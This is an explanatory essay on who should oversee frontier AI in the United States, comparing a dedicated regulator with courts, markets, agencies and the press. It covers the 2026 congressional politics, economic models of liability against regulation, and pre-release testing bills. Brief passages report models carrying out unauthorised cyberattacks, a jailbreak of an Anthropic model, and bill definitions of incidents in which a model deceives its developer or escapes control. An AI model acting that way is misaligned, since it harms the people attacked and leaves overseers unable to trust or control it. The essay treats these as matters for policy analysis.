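# Who should oversee advanced AI: one expert regulator, or courts, markets, the press and several agencies

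## The institutions on offer and where the choice stands in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model one year may be an ordinary product the next. A handful of developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Two years ago most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), today's frontier models solve complex multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

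AI developers know far more about their systems than any government does, they earn money by releasing them quickly, and much of the harm from a bad failure would fall on people who never bought the product. Governments have faced this combination in medicines, aviation and banking, and have responded with differing amounts of inspection, litigation, insurance and publicity. The United States has not yet decided how to oversee frontier AI. It could create one expert agency, or it could focus on the institutions that already restrain companies.

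### Five kinds of overseer

Overseers differ first in when they act. Oversight before the event requires developers to follow rules, pass tests or get permission before any harm occurs. Oversight after the event imposes penalties, damages or exposure once harm has occurred. This can still prevent harm, but only because companies that expect these consequences take more care.

A dedicated regulator is a public agency whose main task is overseeing advanced AI, with its own technical staff and legal powers. Its officials would act mostly before harm occurs. They could demand test results and inspect a developer's safeguards, and in stronger versions they could refuse permission to release a model. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement authority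 like the Food and Drug Administration's.

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and only when someone sues. Their main tool is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A judge can also order a company to stop doing something and make it hand over internal documents during the case. Nobody in government has to foresee the particular harm, but someone has to suffer it, or nearly suffer it, and then prove who was responsible.

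Markets can put financial pressure on developers. Customers can refuse to buy a model that no outsider has checked, insurers can charge a careless developer more or decline to cover it, and investors can sell their stakes. Private auditors serve all three groups by inspecting developers for a fee. The pressure can come before or after harm, and it has no legal force unless a statute gives it some, for example by licensing auditors to check developers against goals that the state has set.

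Several existing agencies could also share the work, each using the powers it has in its own field. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and bank supervisors oversee lending. State governments could contribute too, since they pass their own laws and their attorneys general sue companies. Some of these bodies act before harm occurs and some act afterward, but none has overseeing the general-purpose model itself as its main job.

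The press cannot compel or punish anyone, but reporters, and the whistleblowers inside companies who talk to them, can prompt others to act by revealing what a company or an agency would prefer to keep quiet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case from the AI chip trade. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned two weeks later. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, members of both parties pressed for tighter export controls, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. According to the Times, the department's own agents had already spent months investigating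 Megaspeed, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department. (A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure.) So officials had long known of the suspicions, but the public restriction came only after the newspaper published its report. Investors had a shorter-lived effect, since Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, once President Trump had lobbied its directors.

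### Capture, opacity and preemption

Much of the argument about these institutions turns on three ways in which oversight can go wrong or go missing.

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the industry for information, expect to work there later, or hear from few other people. In January 2026, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had objected to the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI because of their deep ties to large technology companies, although the commission only develops policy and regulates nobody. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticize the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held for senators in 2023. They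 write that technology executives had extraordinary access, while neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of the AI bills of those years. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations may be true, so the forums are better evidence of unequal access than of its effects.

Opacity is the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what outsiders can find out. It is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Reporters and customers can at least try a public product, but hardly anyone outside the company can observe an internal one. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand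 why they do what they do. Her institute campaigns for compulsory audits and so has a stake in the argument. If she is right, though, developers face this difficulty too, and so would an inspector with full access to the company.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. Companies that want a single national rulebook tend to favour the ceiling. The choice matters to anyone relying on state oversight, because a ceiling in a weak federal law would leave less oversight than before.

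### Washington after the November elections

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Knapp (2026) wrote in August, in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, that as a result developers lack clear legal obligations, federal agencies lack formal direction, and the public can hardly tell who is responsible for the most advanced systems. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for such laws, but his opponents would describe these facts in much the same way. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but has no power to regulate. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, which Trump rescinded soon after returning to office.

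State laws, led by those of California, New York and Illinois, fill part of the gap, as does a voluntary accord that the heads of six large technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Knapp argues that the leading state laws are becoming a national standard in practice, which would weaken the usual case for preemption, the fear of fifty conflicting rulebooks. That argument holds as long as the states keep copying one another. After November's elections, Democrats hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and will have new attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

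Congress changes hands on 3 January 2027. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so that figure may include people who were angry about a data centre and an electricity bill but had no view on who should test frontier models.

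These majorities are large, but they cannot make law alone. Senate rules let 41 senators block most bills, according to Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026), so Democrats need at least four Republicans to get a typical bill to a vote. Trump could also veto a bill, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. When reporters asked him about the new Senate leadership, he said "we have the power of veto" but added that both sides wanted deals, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican members of the House.

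A statute therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republicans willing to defy him, and either is possible. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored a liability bill with a Democrat. But AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should preempt state law.

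The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. From January its committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a running list of the technology inquiries that members have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hearings can make facts public and embarrass a company, so for the next two years Congress will be more like the press than a regulator. A chair can demand documents from the administration but cannot force it to comply.

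### The dispute over committees

Before Congress can decide who should oversee AI, it has to decide which of its members should write the law. Congress does most of its detailed work in standing committees, which are permanent and each cover a set of subjects. A committee's chair controls its agenda and decides which bills come to a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). No committee has sole responsibility for AI, which touches the subjects of nearly all of them.

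Several senators want a congressional committee devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján, Democrat of New Mexico, called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, put the idea to both candidates for Senate leader in a letter that described the committee as a complement to existing ones. Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. It would not take over the standing committees' legislative work, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

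Senators with leading roles on existing committees were less enthusiastic. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who will probably chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not endorse the plan either. The House has the same dispute. Hakeem Jeffries, its likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, and by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The resistance has little to do with party. When Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sought a House select committee in early 2025, he told Axios (2025) that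 existing committees were pushing back because they thought he wanted to take their territory.

Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports a new committee, and the Senate has not decided whether to create one.

This is the main question on a smaller scale, a choice between one specialised committee and several established ones that each know part of the subject. The arguments are also similar. A single committee could build expertise and would be clearly accountable for the result. The standing committees already have staff, experience and half-written bills, while a new panel would spend its first months hiring. The choice may also affect what kind of law results. A bill from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell of Washington will probably chair, is likely to give new powers to the Commerce Department, which that committee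 oversees. The Judiciary Committee deals with courts and lawsuits, so it would be more likely to write a liability law.

### A choice at the margin

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a single institution to oversee AI alone. Van Hollen's plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority* (Giella, 2026), would require independent evaluation of leading developers, make them legally accountable for the risks they create, and include a competition bill and stronger scrutiny by existing committees. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, government authority to halt dangerous deployments, and liability rules. Even Sanders and his House ally Greg Casar, whose bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, do not propose to end the courts' role.

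People disagree about where additional money, legal power and expertise should go. Suppose Congress paid for two hundred engineers who understand frontier models and whom developers would also like to hire. They could staff a new agency, expand CAISI, spread out across the FTC and state attorneys general's offices, or work as expert witnesses for judges who have never seen a training run. They could not do all of these. Legal power is less scarce, since Congress could give a regulator, licensed auditors and injured plaintiffs all the right to see a developer's internal test results. But each additional holder makes a leak more likely, and companies will fight each grant of access.

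The institutions will sometimes contradict one another, so one of them also has to lead. A developer may pass every test a regulator sets and then cause a disaster that the tests missed. Congress would have to decide whether the regulator's approval protects the developer in court.

People who accept all this still rank the institutions differently, mainly because of three disputes. The first is whether courts, customers and reporters can learn enough about frontier systems to do their part, or whether only officials with a legal right of entry can. The second is whether the industry could capture a single agency more easily than a scattered set of judges, states and newspapers, or whether a single agency is merely a more visible target. The third concerns harms so large that no company could pay for them. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for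 the harm it might cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. If frontier models can do harm on that scale, penalties afterwards may come too late and be too small, and the case for oversight before the event depends heavily on how likely such harm is.

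## How economists compare regulators with courts

Economists studied the choice between regulators and courts long before frontier AI models existed, with dams, dangerous drugs and railway accidents in mind. Much of the later work builds on four questions that Shavell asked about any dangerous activity in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

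Liability lets a company decide how much care is enough, expecting to pay if it decides badly, while regulation gives that decision to officials, so it matters who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own operations better. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) asks how much an authority could know about the chance that a particular tree in Shavell's backyard would damage a particular neighbour's garage. Officials do better where the danger is obvious to everyone, such as explosives in a tunnel, or where judging it takes epidemiology or other specialist knowledge that a single company has little reason to pay for.

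A company has too little reason to be careful if it could not pay the damages it would owe, or if nobody would sue it. A dam collapse, for example, can easily cause more damage than the dam's owner could pay for. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source (a lung cancer could come from the workplace, X-rays or neither), if the harm appears only after many years, or if each of them loses too little to bother. Opacity in AI would have a similar effect by hiding whose carelessness caused a loss.

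Courts cost less to run than a regulator because they act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect and a single trial over a disaster could cost more than years of inspections.

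### A model of care, harm and lawsuits

Shavell's 1983 paper turns these questions into a small model, leaving out running costs. A company spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The company has assets worth y, and if it causes harm there is a chance q that someone sues. It then has to pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. (Under the alternative rule, negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care.)

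Society bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected harm, p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would cause. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A company facing liability counts the harm only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and only up to the value of its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The two sums match only when a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on care. A more dangerous company still spends more than a safer one, but once the harm exceeds its assets, greater harm no longer increases its spending.

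The regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm any particular company could do, so it has to set one standard of care for all of them. Its best choice is the standard that would suit a company with average potential harm. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little. But the regulator does not have to wait for a lawsuit, so a company can't avoid the standard by being poor or hard to sue.

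If a country had to pick only one system, regulation would be better when q or y is low enough, or when companies are similar enough for one standard to fit them all. A country can also use both, and Shavell shows when it should:

- If q or y is very low, regulation alone is best. Fear of a lawsuit would not push any company beyond the standard, so liability adds nothing.
- If q or y falls short by less than that, both together are best, usually with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. The more dangerous companies go beyond the standard anyway to avoid paying damages, so the regulator can relax it for the safer ones.
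- If a lawsuit is certain and every company can pay in full, liability alone gives the ideal result.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A company that spends x billion dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. The chance of an accident is therefore 10% if the company spends nothing, 3.7% if it spends $1 billion and 1.4% if it spends $2 billion. Half the companies could cause $20 billion of harm, and the other half could cause $200 billion.

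Ideally, each company spends on care until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. With this p(x), that happens when x equals the natural logarithm of h/10, which leaves expected harm of 1 for either company. The safer company should spend ln 2, or 0.69, for a total cost to society of 1.69. The dangerous company should spend ln 20, or 3.00, for a total of 4.00. The average total is 2.84, the lowest any system can achieve.

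A regulator that cannot tell the companies apart sets its standard for the average harm of 110, which requires care of ln 11, or 2.40. The safer company now spends too much on care and costs society 2.58, while the dangerous one spends too little and costs 4.22. The average is 3.40.

Suppose that courts replace the regulator, with q = 0.5 and y = 100. The safer company expects an accident to cost it half of 20, or 10. That is too little to make any care worth buying, so it spends nothing and society bears expected harm of 2. The dangerous company expects an accident to cost it half of its 100 in assets, so it spends ln 5, or 1.61, on care, which leaves expected harm of 4 and a total of 5.61. The average for the two companies is 3.80, which is worse than under the regulator. Using both systems doesn't help, because the threat of a lawsuit would not push either company past the standard of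 2.40.

If y rises to 400 and q stays at 0.5, the safer company still spends nothing. The dangerous one can pay in full, so it expects to lose half of 200. It spends ln 10, or 2.30, and its total cost to society is 4.30. Liability alone now gives an average cost of 3.15, which is lower than the regulator's. Using both lowers the average further, to 3.00, if the regulator cuts its standard from 2.40 to 0.69. The safer company then takes the ideal amount of care, and the dangerous one still spends 2.30 because it could owe damages.

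If q = 1 and y is at least 200, each company expects to pay for all the harm it does, so both spend the ideal amount without any standard.

| Chance of a lawsuit and assets | One standard alone | Liability alone | Both together | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, y = 100 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.40 | Regulation alone |
| q = 0.5, y = 400 | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.00 | Both together |
| q = 1, y = 200 or more | 3.40 | 2.84 | 2.84 | Liability alone |

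*Average cost to society per company, in billions of dollars. The ideal is 2.84.*

When q is 0.5, using both systems overtakes regulation alone once assets pass about 120, and liability alone overtakes it at about 140. In that range, a modest error in estimating what a developer could pay would change which approach works best.

Courts could also make up for the lawsuits that never happen by awarding more than the harm done. With y = 400, double damages would give the dangerous company a 50% chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 200, and the average cost would fall to the ideal 2.84. With y = 100, the dangerous company has nothing more to lose, so double damages would improve only the safer company's behaviour, and liability alone would still cost 3.65.

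The gain from using both regulation and liability depends on whether a company that has met its regulatory requirements can still be sued, as Shavell notes it generally can. Suppose Congress instead created a compliance defence, under which a firm that met regulatory or certified standards could not be held liable, or would be presumed careful. If the defence ruled out liability entirely, the dangerous company would take only as much care as the standard required. If the standard stayed at 0.69, the average cost would rise to 6.19, more than twice the ideal. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to 2.40, and liability would add nothing.

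A regulator of frontier AI may do better than the model predicts. The whole gap between 3.40 and 2.84 comes from the regulator's inability to tell companies apart. If it knew each company's h, it could set a separate requirement for each and reach the ideal whatever the values of q and y. That would be impractical for thousands of factories, but an agency could plausibly do it for a handful of developers. It would still have to find out how dangerous each one was, and a developer facing a stricter requirement would have reason to understate the danger.

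### When the regulator knows something companies do not

The model so far assumes that every company knows how much harm it could do. Shavell extends it by splitting the harm into a part that differs between companies, which only the company knows, and a part that is the same for all of them, which only the regulator knows. Companies have to act on their best guess of the shared part. If they guess too low, they take too little care even when a lawsuit is certain and they could pay in full, and a standard can correct this. If they guess too high, fear of damages already makes them careful enough or too careful, and a standard may add only cost.

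In his example, the part that companies know ranges from $0 to $90,000, and the common part is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, so companies assume $10,000. Each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued. When the companies' guess is right, the best policy is liability plus a standard requiring $70 of care. The standard should rise to $81 if the common part is really $20,000, and there should be no standard if it is $0. Regulation alone is worse than liability alone in all three cases, because companies can pay most claims and will usually face them.

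Even in AI, a government might know about a risk that developers cannot take into account because they have never heard of it. For example, its intelligence agencies might learn that a hostile state was trying to steal a certain kind of model. If officials could warn developers and developers believed them, liability would work better and there would be less need for a standard. The argument for a standard is therefore strongest when the government cannot share what it knows.

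Customers can misjudge risk too. In *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks*, Miceli, Rabon and Segerson (2012) found that regulation and liability work equally well when all consumers face the same expected harm and judge it correctly. When consumers misjudge it, liability works better, because expected damages raise the price and buyers respond to the higher price. But the price can include only the damages the company expects to pay, so a low q or y would weaken this effect too.

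### When a company can buy its way out

Shavell's model does not include bribing a judge or dragging out a case until the other side runs out of money. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) start from these possibilities in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*. They use "subversion" for anything a company does to escape punishment, including threats, bribes, delay and donations to an official's political opponents. A company will choose subversion whenever it costs less than the penalty.

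The best system then depends on how large a penalty each one needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the risk of paying by only five percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to make the precaution worthwhile. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing even if there is an accident, so the precaution removes the full 10% risk and a penalty just above $10 billion is enough. A regulator can fine a company before any accident. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing that the precaution is missing, the fine only has to be just above $2 billion. A company that could escape any penalty by spending $5 billion would therefore skip the precaution under either liability rule but take it under the regulator.

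Regulation is cruder, however. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that some companies gain no safety from the precaution and that the regulator can't tell which ones, so it makes every company pay for it. This is worthwhile only if the harm avoided at some companies exceeds the money wasted at the others. Courts that can resist subversion do better because they can spare the companies that wouldn't benefit. If companies would subvert even the regulator to escape its small fine, the best policy is to do nothing, because any rule would only produce corruption.

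Penalties have to grow with the size of the company, but the model assumes that the price of subverting a judge does not. As companies grow, strict liability therefore fails first, then negligence, and regulation becomes the best system left. "The Rise of the Regulatory State", by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, argues that this happened in the United States between 1887 and 1917, a period that includes the Progressive Era. In 1832 an incomplete government survey found 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000. By 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. Industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year by 1900. A worker's family received eight months' pay on average after a fatal accident, and in about 40% of cases it received nothing.

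The economists' evidence of subversion comes mostly from historians and campaigning journalists. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each had judges and legislators who issued orders on request, and Gould won by paying higher bribes. Albert Cardozo, a New York judge who owed his post to a political machine, freed several hundred known criminals who might be useful to it. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887, then passed a food and drug law in 1906 and the Federal Reserve Act in 1913.

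This evidence is good support for the claim that the courts failed, but weaker support for the rest of the argument. Bribery was not the only cause of low compensation. Legal rules also kept it low, since a worker's family usually had to prove that the employer was negligent, and lost if the worker or a colleague was partly at fault. Glaeser and Shleifer blame political pressure from manufacturers for those rules too, but a judge could have honestly believed the rules were right. They also admit that the reforms came years or even decades after companies had grown too large for the courts to control, and that efficiency does not usually drive policy. A comparison of Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s comes closer to a test. Poland set up a strict securities regulator, while the Czech Republic relied mainly on its courts. The Polish stock market grew quickly and the Czech one collapsed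 amid fraud, although the two countries may have differed in many other ways.

The argument does not transfer easily to a powerful AI regulator. Regulators do better in this model because their penalties are modest. If a regulator could block the release of a model that had cost a company billions of dollars, the company would have as much reason to subvert the regulator as a court. A company could also grow so large that even modest fines were worth escaping. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret other Progressive reforms as attempts to prevent such subversion. Civil service protection made officials harder to bribe, and antitrust law aimed to make companies smaller.

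### Agencies and judges

*Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (Posner, 2010) compares the institutions as they are today, without a formal model. Agencies and courts differ in three main ways besides when they act. Agencies mostly write precise rules, while courts apply broad standards such as "due care". Agencies employ specialists, whereas judges are generalists. Public officials enforce regulations, but private people bring most lawsuits. These are only tendencies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission works mainly through proceedings held after a violation, and the Food and Drug Administration applies a broad standard of safety and efficacy before a drug goes on sale.

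The difference between rules and standards matters in a field that changes quickly. A rule such as a speed limit is cheap to enforce, but it does not account for the weather, the driver's skill or anything else that was left out or not foreseen when it was written. A standard such as a requirement to drive carefully covers all of these, but nobody knows what it means in a close case until a court has ruled. A precise rule for frontier models could miss whatever the next generation learns to do, while a broad standard would leave developers guessing and leave much of the decision to whoever enforces it.

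Posner credits agencies with expertise, large staffs and more freedom to change course than judges, whom precedent constrains. But political appointees run agencies and congressional committees watch them closely, which he thinks makes them easier to capture. He considers federal judges very hard to buy because they have secure tenure, though they lack technical knowledge, have few staff and follow cumbersome procedures. Posner was a federal appeals judge, which may have raised his opinion of judges relative to agency heads.

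Posner seems to disagree with Glaeser and Shleifer about who is easier to corrupt, mostly because they describe different times. The corrupt judges of the 19th century often owed their posts to political machines. Glaeser and Shleifer write that as the country became more orderly, worries about corrupt judges receded and worries about captured regulators grew. Some of the older problem remains, because most injury claims arise under state law and voters in many states elect their judges. Some of the judges hearing AI cases would therefore have less protection from pressure than Posner had as a federal judge.

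Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, makes a broader case against relying on courts. He argues that if courts settled disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially, contracts and lawsuits could deal with most harm and there would be little need for regulation, but he doubts that courts do this. One study he cites covered 5,000 bankruptcy filings and found that some judges consistently favoured creditors more than others did. Another found that state courts had disagreed for thirty years about a single rule in very similar construction disputes. Complex technical cases are harder still, since the judge has to learn the subject from experts paid by the two sides. These findings do not show that regulators are more consistent than judges. Shleifer also concedes that an industry may capture regulators much more than it captures judges, who have no long-term relationships with companies.

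Posner's case for acting beforehand is clearest when the possible harms are very large. Suppose that the threat of lawsuits prevented 99% of building collapses, and the threat of prison prevented only 10% of drug offences. The remaining collapses could still do more damage than all the remaining offences, and if that damage also exceeded the cost of a building code, the code would be justified. Deterrence also tends to be weakest for the worst harms, because the companies that cause them are the most likely to be unable to pay the damages. Posner also points out that a regulator can test every new drug before millions of people take it, but cannot approve every surgical operation in advance. Frontier models are more like drugs, since there are few of them and each reaches many people. But a model's behaviour depends on what its users ask of it, so regulators are likely to learn less from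 testing it before release than they would from a drug trial.

Posner does not recommend relying on one institution. Almost every existing system mixes agencies and courts, and he sees this as a protection because an interest group then has to "buy" both. If the Food and Drug Administration lets an unsafe drug through, injured patients can still sue, which gives manufacturers a reason to do more than the rules require. Using both causes delay, duplicates work and makes the outcome less certain. A single authority may be better where speed is essential. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, rather than a bankruptcy court, deals with failed commercial banks.

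He also compares creating a new agency with giving new powers to an existing one, a choice Congress would face with CAISI. Expanding an existing body is quicker and cheaper, causes fewer fights over territory and is easier to undo. But its staff may resist the change, and the new work may compete with the old. A new agency can attract committed people from outside government, and Congress can judge it on a single task. But it takes longer to set up and is hard to abolish if it turns out badly.

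### Why neither wins in general

Thomas and Thomas (2022), in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, argue that neither courts nor regulators are preferable in every case, because judges and regulators can both be biased and powerful parties can subvert either. They reject the idea that regulation has proved itself the better system. They would look at how a particular institution is designed, including whether one body decides or several do, and whether other parties can contest the decisions. An agency that is open to challenge may be more like a good court than like a secretive agency.

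They also find it surprising that Shleifer defends regulation, since his work with colleagues found that more heavily regulated countries tend to be more corrupt without having better public or private goods. His 2010 chapter itself cites a study of 85 countries in which rules on starting a business were associated with corruption and poor government and did little for efficiency. He also calls regulators and courts imperfect alternatives. Both sides therefore agree on comparing institutions case by case, but they disagree about whether the growth of regulation over the past century was, on the whole, an improvement.

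Thomas and Thomas see competition, both between interest groups and between governments, as the main protection. Posner describes how competition between overseers can go wrong. A bank may be able to choose between a state and a federal charter, so a state regulator funded by fees has a reason to attract banks by regulating them leniently. A company cannot choose among the two antitrust agencies and fifty state attorneys general, and each additional overseer makes it more likely that someone will catch a violation, but also raises companies' compliance costs.

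## The case for a single expert regulator

The case for a dedicated regulator begins with the shortage of specialists who can tell whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers employ many of these specialists, and if the rest were divided among several institutions, none would have enough to test a model thoroughly. A single agency's staff could also check one company's model for weaknesses they had found in another's. They could use secret intelligence as well. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

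Supporters also want the regulator to have a legal right of access to models. CAISI tests a model only if its developer agrees, and an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 left this unchanged. The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that a company can leave such a scheme at any time.

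The last argument for a single regulator is that it could stop a release before anyone is hurt. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. New medicines and nuclear reactors do need permission first, but the comparison with cars is weak because American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards and the government mostly checks afterwards.

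*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows more directly from nuclear oversight. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the framework, a similar scale for AI would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would write the scale within six months, together with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Independent examiners would then work inside the AI companies, as federal examiners do at large banks.

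Sexton's best argument is that the government already blocks models, but without a proper procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The administration lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe, and Sexton notes that it took no such action against an OpenAI model with similar abilities. The Fable 5 case suggests that critics of a licensing agency should compare it with improvised orders from the White House, rather than with a free market in models, as they often do.

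### How a gate before release would work

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Various bills contain parts of such a requirement, though, and it is possible to trace how they would apply to one model.

The first piece is a threshold that decides which models are covered. It is usually based on the computing power used in training, and several bills set it at 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, well before anyone knows what the model can do. Some bills add a financial test to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). Every developer above 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report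 on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years must also write and follow a safety plan. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to its model before the first release and again after any substantial modification. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

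The next step is testing, which the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, describes most fully. Teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break the model's safeguards, using techniques at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. Some tests would be classified. The government could demand the training data, the underlying code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards, so testers could learn both what the model can do and how well the safeguards hide it.

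The agency then needs a test and a deadline for its decision. The FRONTIER Act contains a possible test, under which a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although the bill uses it for private auditors' assessments and not for release decisions. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days from submission to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the NSA recommends changes, release would generally depend on making them. If it has not finished by the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

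The rule for what happens when a regulator misses its review deadline may matter more than any other detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework on this point. Under that framework, CAISI must test every model before release but cannot block one, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. The testing requirement therefore holds only as far as CAISI's staffing allows. If a missed deadline instead meant refusal, a staff shortage would amount to a ban. Congress could reduce the problem by funding enough staff, but it decides funding every year, while the rule would be permanent.

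A regulator has options between releasing a model to everyone and blocking it. Sexton would let people who defend critical infrastructure use a model first, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. He also wants any decision to block or release a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. A developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't reverse a release once it has published the model's weights.

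After a model's release, the agency would watch for safety problems. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights, loss of control and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

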